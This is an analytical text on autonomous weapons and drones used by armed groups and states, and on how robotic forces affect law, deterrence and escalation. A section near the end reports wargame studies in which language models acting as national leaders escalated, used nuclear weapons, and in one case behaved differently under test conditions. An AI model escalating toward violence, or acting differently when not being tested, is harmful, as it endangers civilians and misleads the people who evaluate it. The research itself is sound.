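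Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* reports Lyammouri's claim that fighters in the region also use AI programs that run offline. He says they use them to avoid detection and jamming, produce training material and write press releases. He does not mention selecting targets.

**Myanmar's resistance groups** took up arms after the army seized power in 2021, and drones are their only air force. They adapted quadcopters and farm drones, then began to assemble their own. In November 2024, they attacked two bases with 24 drones after nearly a year of planning. Some of their longer-range drones may have followed preset routes.

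**Mexico's criminal groups** mostly drop explosives from small commercial drones. They attack civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs more often than soldiers or police. Of the 221 incidents, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people in total. Investigators have not identified the group behind 136 of the incidents. In Colombia, such attacks rose from one in 2023 to 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to ACLED counts cited by The Guardian (2026).

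### Laws for fighters and laws for governments

Humanitarian law applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict", including insurgents who never signed the Conventions. It protects civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight through injury, illness, detention or any other cause. Customary law adds the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. Courts can also punish individual members of armed groups. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted Dominic Ongwen, a former brigade commander in the Lord's Resistance Army.

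The law of war applies only if the fighting is intense enough and the armed group is organised enough, and lawyers disagree about whether Mexico's cartels meet this test. If the law of war doesn't apply, human rights law and ordinary criminal law govern the violence, and killing villagers with a drone is still a crime.

The duties meant to catch a bad firing rule before anyone uses it fall on states. Only states can join Additional Protocol I, so only they must carry out its weapons reviews. Export promises and any design standards in a future protocol would also bind governments, which could then impose them on companies. If an armed group builds drones in a workshop, no government lawyer checks whether the software recognises a white flag.

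A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could still cover armed groups. A 2001 amendment extended the treaty's existing restrictions to every party to a civil war in a state that has accepted the amendment. If a new protocol did the same, prosecutors could charge a fighter under any national law that made the banned use a crime, but nobody would have inspected the weapon before its use.

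### What holds armed groups back

Some armed groups limit themselves because they depend on the people around them for food, shelter and recruits. In Myanmar, for example, resistance drones jammed by the army can fall on houses. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports that the resulting deaths are one reason the resistance cut back its use of drones. In November 2023, a jammed drone carrying a bomb destroyed a monastery and injured a young monk.

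Wider evidence suggests that armed groups lose support when they kill civilians. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) compared civilian deaths in Iraq with the number of insurgent attacks that followed. Attacks tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians and to fall after insurgents did, perhaps because residents then passed more information to the other side. The finding comes from one war, and losing civilian support matters little to a group that rules by terror or funds itself with drug money.

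Armed groups can also make formal promises. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of groups to sign deeds renouncing anti-personnel mines and accepting outside monitoring. It could try the same with autonomous weapons that target people, though compliance would be harder to check.

Sponsors and the threat of reprisal have less predictable effects. A sponsor that fears a wider war may tell its client to hold back, but it may also choose a client to do what the sponsor would not do openly. Reprisals deter a group that governs a city more than one that hides in the bush.

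Lack of means is the best-documented restraint. Lyammouri and Milnes think the Sahel's armed groups are short of drones rather than skill, because they have no state sponsor and no industry. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that carries out most of the region's drone attacks, has shown no new capability for over a year. It mainly uses drones to drop explosives, so the drones can return and be reused.

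Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of training and used up 180 drones in practice, seven for every drone that flew in the attack. Software that replaced pilots would reduce both, so limited capacity may become a weaker restraint as recognition software improves.

### If the other side will not stop

Some governments say that they might stop developing autonomous weapons, but others would not. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) observes that this belief fuels an arms race, because each side develops the technology in self-defence and so advances it. Applied to armed groups, the argument runs:

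1. Some groups will use autonomous weapons without lawful rules, whatever states do.
2. An army that keeps its own rules gives up an advantage and gets no restraint in return.
3. It is therefore pointless for the army to keep them.

The premises are plausible for some groups. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likewise judged that arms control was critical but unlikely to stop motivated non-state attackers. But the conclusion does not follow, because an army owes its duties to civilians, not to the enemy. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. A woman in a Malian village that JNIM controls has made no bargain with Mali's army, so JNIM's crimes cannot cancel her protection. Soldiers who surrender keep their protection for the same reason, even if their comrades murder prisoners.

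The military argument against restraint is that a side which restrains itself may lose. In the game between two states, a state that kept its rule when the other did not scored 0, and would have scored 1 by dropping it. A government that might lose a war has a serious reason to care about that difference. If its opponent is a group that will never restrain itself, neither inspections nor patience will raise the score above 0 while it keeps its rule.

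The size of the difference depends on which rule the army keeps. Nets, jammers and guns that shoot down drones best protect a base from a group's drones. Rules that spare civilians and surrendering soldiers hardly limit these defences, since an incoming drone has nobody aboard, and the ICRC's proposed ban would leave them lawful. An autonomous weapon that hunts people would be a poor defence against a quadcopter. In the Sahel, defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents, so their most obvious weakness is a lack of counter-drone defences.

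The Iraqi evidence also suggests that an army may provoke more attacks by loosening its rules for when to fire. The argument against restraint is stronger when the enemy is a state that can build hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons and send them ahead of its infantry. Even then, it supports using such weapons against the enemy's forces but gives no reason to stop sparing civilians.

### Governments that attack their own people

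Armed groups and mobs carried out about two-thirds of the violence against civilians that ACLED recorded worldwide in 2025. State forces carried out 35%, up from 20% in 2020. Myanmar's military accounted for nearly a third of the violence by state forces against their own citizens. Its drone strikes had killed at least 191 people by May 2025, at least 158 of them civilians.

ACLED writes that the military's explosive drones "hover, identify targets, and then launch their own attacks". This could describe either autonomous weapons or drones with a pilot watching the video, and ACLED presents no evidence that software chose the targets. The military has also killed civilians with jets and motorised paragliders, so it doesn't need autonomous weapons to do so.

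It might also want autonomous weapons because they cannot desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. Its soldiers often desert, and it has turned to forced recruitment. The September text agreed in Geneva deals only with international humanitarian law (IHL), so it would not cover the use of these weapons against protesters in peacetime. Human rights law would still apply. It allows police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, a judgment at least as difficult as those IHL requires.

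Foreign suppliers make repression easier. China and Russia continue to supply Myanmar's military, according to The Week's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* (2026). Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Turkey supplied armed drones to at least ten African states between the start of 2022 and early 2025, and that several of them used the drones against insurgents and killed many civilians. Drone Wars UK also counted about 943 civilians killed by drone strikes in African countries in the three years to November 2024, according to allAfrica's *Sahel*. These drones were mostly remotely piloted, and their pilots did not prevent the deaths.

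A government can also let a proxy do the killing. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state that arms and trains a group is responsible for the group's crimes only if it had effective control of the operations in question. Autonomous weapons could complicate this test, because a sponsor that supplies drones with the target library already loaded has made part of the choice of targets, which it would have left to the group had it supplied rifles. No court has yet decided whether that would count as effective control.

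### Export controls and limits built into products

Myanmar provides the best evidence that cutting supplies can work. In September 2024 the military asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the resistance. China also closed some border crossings, and the price of a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. ZMINA reports a steeper rise, from $500 to $6,000 for a home-built drone, and says the groups could no longer buy even batteries. The resistance's drone attacks declined, though better jamming and a falling currency also contributed.

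Export controls had unusual advantages in Myanmar because one country supplied most of the parts, shared a land border with the buyers and wanted the controls to work. That country was also helping a military that bombs civilians. Exporters choose which side their controls limit, and they may not choose the side that breaks the law.

Controls on chips have a worse record. The United States has restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, but Russian drones still carry Nvidia computers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) calls restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. That seems right for software, which nobody can stop at a border, and for small numbers of chips, but it is less clear that restrictions are futile for the thousands of motors and batteries used in a long campaign, particularly when a group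 is short of drones.

allAfrica's *Sahel Militants Turn Civilian Drones Into Deadly Weapons* suggests that West African governments draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, is not a member.

Manufacturers can also build limits into the drones. *Geofencing* is software that stops a drone from flying in a forbidden area. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition tried to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Islamic State reportedly found ways around it, although Rassler says it remains unclear whether these workarounds succeeded. Geofencing does not stop a drone that a group assembles from parts. Manufacturers can also withdraw the restrictions. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of small drones, replaced most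 of its flight bans in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

Serial numbers may be more useful. Investigators used them to trace nine recovered Islamic State drones through their sellers and found suppliers that prosecutors had not identified. Tracing can help police close the supply route for further drones, but it cannot prevent the first attack.

### Defending against the drones

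Jamming is often the cheapest defence. One small resistance group in Myanmar went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. But jamming works much less well against fibre-optic and autonomous drones, which need no radio link. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, a well-equipped base stopped about 90% of ordinary drones but only 51% of fibre-optic ones.

Israel has more money and technical skill than any army in the Sahel. It tested over 100 countermeasures against Hezbollah's cheap, human-piloted quadcopters but had not removed the threat by August 2026. Ynet's *Hezbollah's nighttime FPV drones raise alarm in IDF* reports that Israel put up more nets, kept its troops moving and sharply reduced its use of bulldozers, which had become easy targets.

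Drones can also outnumber the interceptors a base has ready. At Gao, a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the 25 drones, but a well-equipped base keeps only about six interceptors ready to fire. Giving soldiers smoke grenades and training them to hide behind the smoke costs much less, and in the simulation it cut casualties by 17% to 25%, even at bases with no other equipment. Smoke could also hide soldiers from an autonomous drone's camera, but it might hide a white flag if they tried to surrender.

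## How robotic forces change the decision to fight

Legal firing rules cover only how armies fight. Robotic forces may also affect whether a government goes to war, because they make fighting cheaper and faster. Antena 3 reports that in November 2026 John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, said war was getting close to having almost no people on the battlefield, and that the lines Western civilisation had tried to draw between war and civilian life were breaking down. Taking soldiers off the battlefield could make those lines even harder to maintain.

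### A battle between machines

Suppose states A and B both claim an island and agree to settle the dispute with a battle in an empty desert. Each sends 10,000 robots, and the side with robots still working at the end gets the island. A wins and nobody dies. Why should B hand over the island?

B has lost some expensive machines, but it still has its people, government and factories. In *Blood and robots*, Erik Gartzke (2019) argues that the loser of such a battle decides whether the dispute is over, because nothing on the battlefield forces it to agree. It can build better robots, find an ally or attack something else. In 1991, Saddam Hussein's army stayed in Kuwait through weeks of bombing by the American-led coalition and left only after the ground war began.

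A treaty that bound both sides to the result of a battle between robots would be hard to enforce. Gartzke compares it to an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets simulate their war on a computer, and the citizens listed as casualties then report to be killed. Either planet would gain by cheating, and the two would probably fight over how to program the simulation. They would not need to run it if they could already agree on who would win.

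The two states also learn less from the battle than they would from an ordinary war. Wars often end when both sides have learned enough to agree on what further fighting would bring. A robot battle shows whose machines are better, but gives little sign of how much suffering either population would accept for the island. Gartzke therefore thinks machines could settle only minor disputes. After losing its robots, B may give up a bare rock but is very unlikely to surrender its capital.

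If B refuses, the fighting moves back towards people in three steps:

1. A attacks B's robot factories, since B could otherwise replace everything it lost.
2. B still refuses, even if robots staffed the factories and the attack killed nobody.
3. A threatens something that B values more than machines, which mainly means its people.

B has a similar reason to attack A's people. By sending robots, A suggests that it is sensitive to casualties and perhaps not very committed, so killing its people might make it back down. Gartzke gives the example of Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. Losing 18 drones would probably not have had the same effect. Gartzke also points to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States turned to heavy bombers partly to avoid another war of trenches, and killed very large numbers of civilians.

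The argument is weaker when A doesn't need B's consent. Gartzke distinguishes *coercion*, making an opponent do something, from *conquest*, taking what the attacker wants. If A's surviving robots can land on the island and hold it, B's refusal changes little until B has rearmed. But states often want things they cannot seize, such as a change of policy, and then they need the loser to cooperate.

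No war has ever been fought without human combatants, so Gartzke's theory is untested. The law also forbids its last step, attacking a city to make its government give in. A robot factory is a military objective, but its workers remain civilians. The theory suggests that states would be more tempted to break this rule once soldiers were no longer dying in battle.

### When war costs fewer soldiers

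Many critics of armed robots fear that governments will use force more often if their own soldiers stay safe. The argument has three steps:

1. The prospect of casualties at home keeps governments out of some wars.
2. Robots reduce those casualties.
3. Governments with robots will therefore fight some wars that they would otherwise have avoided.

A standard model of bargaining shows how this could happen even if neither government wants a war. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, while B puts A's chance at only 50%, because each hides information about its own forces from the other. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, A expects a war to leave it with 70 − 20 = 50. B expects 50 − 20 = 30, so it would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war, and both sides would prefer a deal that gives A between 50 and 70. If robots cut each side's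 losses to 5, A expects 65 from a war, but B would give up at most 55 to avoid one, so no deal satisfies both.

| | War costs each side 20 | War costs each side 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least that A will accept | 50 | 65 |
| Most that B will give up | 70 | 55 |
| Peaceful deal | Any share for A from 50 to 70 | None |

A deal exists only if the combined costs of war are at least as large as the disagreement about its result. Here the disagreement is worth 20 (20% of 100), so combined costs of 40 leave room for a deal, but costs of 10 don't. Gartzke similarly concludes that cheaper war will become more frequent but less decisive. He adds that some weak states will give in without a fight once they see that they cannot win, so some places may become more peaceful while force spreads to others.

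In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that the traditional moral justification of combat depends on each side putting the other at risk. Without this mutual risk, he argued, war has to become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Police may not shoot someone merely for belonging to the other side. If Kahn is right, a lawful firing rule written for war would be too permissive for a force whose own people are never in danger.

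Remotely piloted drones are the closest available test of whether robotic forces lower the threshold for using force. The United States has used them for years in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, often without officially acknowledging the strikes. The clearest evidence of a lower threshold is a legal argument from 2011, when the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" requiring Congress's approval, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. Low risk to Americans weakened a check on the president's decision to use force. But crewed aircraft also flew in that campaign, so this effect cannot be attributed to drones alone.

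Some drone strikes may have replaced a raid by soldiers, or even an invasion, so counting strikes does not show how many happened only because drones were available. Other causes may also matter more than technology. When armed drones were still rare, Conetta (2002), in *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War*, claimed that American policy already accepted a lower threshold for using force, and gave the collapse of the Soviet Union as an important reason.

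The drone record makes it plausible that governments use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Nor does it justify putting soldiers in danger to restrain governments, which owe them protection from needless risk. Governments could instead require a legislative vote before any use of force abroad, even when only machines are at risk.

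### Two lawful rules and an unwanted war

Robots might also start a war that neither government chose. Altmann and the German political scientist Frank Sauer warned in 2017 that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to one another too fast for people to intervene, and Michael Horowitz examined the same danger in 2019. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that people call the result a "flash war".

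A simple model shows how this could happen without anyone breaking the law. Suppose the Blue and Red navies patrol the same strait with robot boats. Each side's boats may fire only at warships that have fired at them. Warships are lawful targets and no civilians are nearby, so both sides' rules satisfy distinction and proportionality. Then a fault makes a Red boat fire one shot.

Let *a* be the average number of shots that Blue fires for each Red shot, and *b* the average number that Red fires for each Blue shot. Blue answers the first shot with *a* shots, and Red answers those with *a* × *b*. Each further exchange multiplies Red's fire by *ab* again, so Red fires

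1, ab, (ab)<sup>2</sup>, (ab)<sup>3</sup>, …

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4, then *ab* is 0.8 and the shooting dies down after about five shots by Red and ten by Blue. Suppose Red had raised *b* to 0.6 the week before, because its boats had seemed to return too little fire in exercises. Then *ab* is 1.2, and the shooting grows by 20% with each exchange. After ten exchanges, Red is firing about six shots at a time and Blue about twelve. If each reply takes ten seconds, the two sides reach this point in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If officers took half an hour over each reply, it would take ten hours, which would leave time for the two sides to talk by telephone.

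Blue's rule is the same in both cases. Its safety depends on *ab*, but Blue does not know *b* because Red keeps its firing rule secret. Blue's lawyers could therefore review Blue's rule without error and still miss the danger. Neither side could work out who was responsible from the rule's legality. Blue's records would correctly show that Red fired first, but Blue could not know that a fault had caused the shot.

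Two rival navies could program their robotic boats to stop after three shots and wait for an officer's orders. An agreement on preventing incidents at sea could also keep the boats apart. But a navy that stops after three shots may lose its boats to a navy that doesn't. A leader who believes the first few minutes will decide the battle has a reason to remove the limit or attack first.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of feedback to a stock-market flash crash. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of the loss. A five-second pause on one exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the trades. Enemies have no shared authority that can pause them both, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

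In other ways, war is less prone to such crashes than the stock market. Boats run out of ammunition, and reinforcements take hours to arrive. Governments would also still have to decide whether to turn a skirmish between boats into a war, unless they had handed that decision to machines too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which they have. Tens of millions of drones guard borders under fixed "red lines", and each violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper line, until almost everyone is dead. The scenario is imagined and is not evidence that such a future is likely. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

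### Attacks without a known attacker

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. The threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked. Someone could assemble drones from parts sold in shops and launch them from a fishing boat or a truck, leaving the victim little evidence of who was responsible. Governments may then expect to attack cheaply and go unpunished.

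On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two oil facilities in Saudi Arabia and briefly cut the country's output by about half. The Houthis claimed the attack. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it, and UN investigators later found it unlikely that the Houthis were responsible. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States openly retaliated with force. Doubt about the attacker may have contributed to their restraint, but the United States accused Iran almost at once, so fear of a larger war probably mattered more.

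Secrecy also limits what an attacker can gain. In Gartzke's account, coercion is an exchange in which the victim gives something up to make the harm stop. An attacker who hides completely cannot say what it wants, so an anonymous attack can serve sabotage or revenge but cannot extract a concession. If the attacker leaves the victim to guess its demands, the victim can also work out whom to punish.

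Mistaken retaliation seems the greater danger. A state that struck back whenever it was 80% sure of the culprit would attack an innocent country about one time in five. An armed group could exploit this by launching drones from one state's territory at another, hoping the two would fight. A firing rule that allowed automatic retaliation would help such a group, because no one would consider who gained from the attack before the state struck back.

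Robots affect deterrence even when everyone knows who owns them. A government that stations 5,000 robots in an ally's country instead of 5,000 soldiers puts no soldiers' lives at stake, so it shows little about what it would sacrifice. But *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less power to call off the response. That loss of control would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

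### Wargames with people

No two robotic armies have fought each other, so researchers use *wargames*, in which players act as commanders or governments in an invented crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with autonomous systems. The players changed how independently their systems acted to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

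RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a Red captain turns his ship away to ease tensions, an opposing officer may understand why, but an automated system will take the turn into account only if its firing rule covers it.

RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But the game does show that people who knew they were using fast machines could still lose control of a crisis. Another RAND study from 2020, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues), adapted a commercial board game to compare how remotely operated and autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles. It did not examine whether they would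 start a war.

### Language models as national leaders

Later researchers replaced the players with language models, which can play hundreds of games cheaply. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulation that Drinkall later adapted. In the original version, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Five models each played ten games from each of three starting points, for a total of 150.

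All five models escalated early on, and none significantly de-escalated over a game. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21% of the actions of the four models trained to behave safely, and about 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, which had no such training. One of its explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

A positive result on Rivera and colleagues' main score does not mean that a model was mostly hostile. The score counts a peaceful action as −2, posturing as 4 and a nuclear strike as 60, so a country that made three peaceful moves and two of posturing would score 2. These weights reflect a reasonable view that one nuclear strike outweighs many peaceful actions.

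Payne ran a more detailed test with newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led nuclear-armed superpowers against rivals in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

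At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into it twice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline.

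| GPT-5.2 | Games with no deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 would have looked safe in a test without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference in the model's behavior.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single questions instead of having them play games. They used 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose actual use in more than 1.9% of answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

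Jensen and colleagues also put each question to each model five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. All five replies agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. A general who asked a model once might therefore get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two rivals signed an arms agreement but each relied on its own model in a crisis, neither could be confident of what the other's model would recommend.

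### What a simulated crisis can show

Payne's 95% is not the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. League and Dawson (2026) report a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, with no set goals and no list of moves to choose from. The states avoided war in the first version and in a second, in which one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which one side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

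League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game, rather than the models' training, may cause the escalation. Some of Payne's games fit this explanation, because their instructions told one side that its opportunity "may not come again", and Claude cited those words as a reason to press its advantage. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's, their games let players write their own moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the menu of moves.

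Running more wargames doesn't remove a bias. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale and gets a very precise but wrong weight. A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Comparing models with people can reveal some of the models' bias. Payne reports that in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated US–China crisis, and the models were more aggressive than the experts. Nobody can make the same check for a nuclear war between great powers, because there has never been one.

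These experiments are good evidence that a small change to the instructions can make a cautious model aggressive, but much weaker evidence about weapons that fire at one another. The models acted as presidents with time to write out their reasons, while a robot boat applies its rule in seconds. Of these experiments, only RAND's deterrence game directly tested the danger in the strait.

### How machines could prevent a war

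Robots may also make leaders less eager to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Holding back would probably have been harder if Iran had killed an American crew. In wargames with security professionals, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than of a crewed aircraft.

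This advantage has drawbacks. Leaders may send drones to places where they would never risk a pilot, so shootdowns may become more common even as each one becomes less dangerous. An enemy that expects no retaliation also has less reason to hold back, which is consistent with RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

Arkin's argument that a robot can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot applies to crises as well as to single attacks. In the strait, Blue could order its boats to take more hits before firing back, which would lower *a* from 2 to 1. With *b* at 0.6, *ab* would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the shooting would stop after two or three shots on each side. Blue could accept the extra hits because nobody is aboard the boats. But it has to choose this rule before the crisis, and the boats have to detect when Red has stopped.

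Cheap autonomous weapons could strengthen defenders. A small country could use thousands of drones to destroy an invader's tanks and ships at a fraction of their price, and a neighbour that expected to lose its army might not invade. Many scholars think war is more likely when attack is easier than defence, but *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that the evidence lags behind the theory. Scholars drew many of their hypotheses from the First World War and then tested them mainly on the same war. The political scientist Ted Hopf compared European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59 and found that wars were about equally frequent in the two periods.

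Stronger defences may prevent wars, but the drones that strengthen them can also help an invader by destroying the defender's tanks. A government that sees its neighbour building thousands of these drones cannot easily tell whether the neighbour fears an invasion or is planning one.
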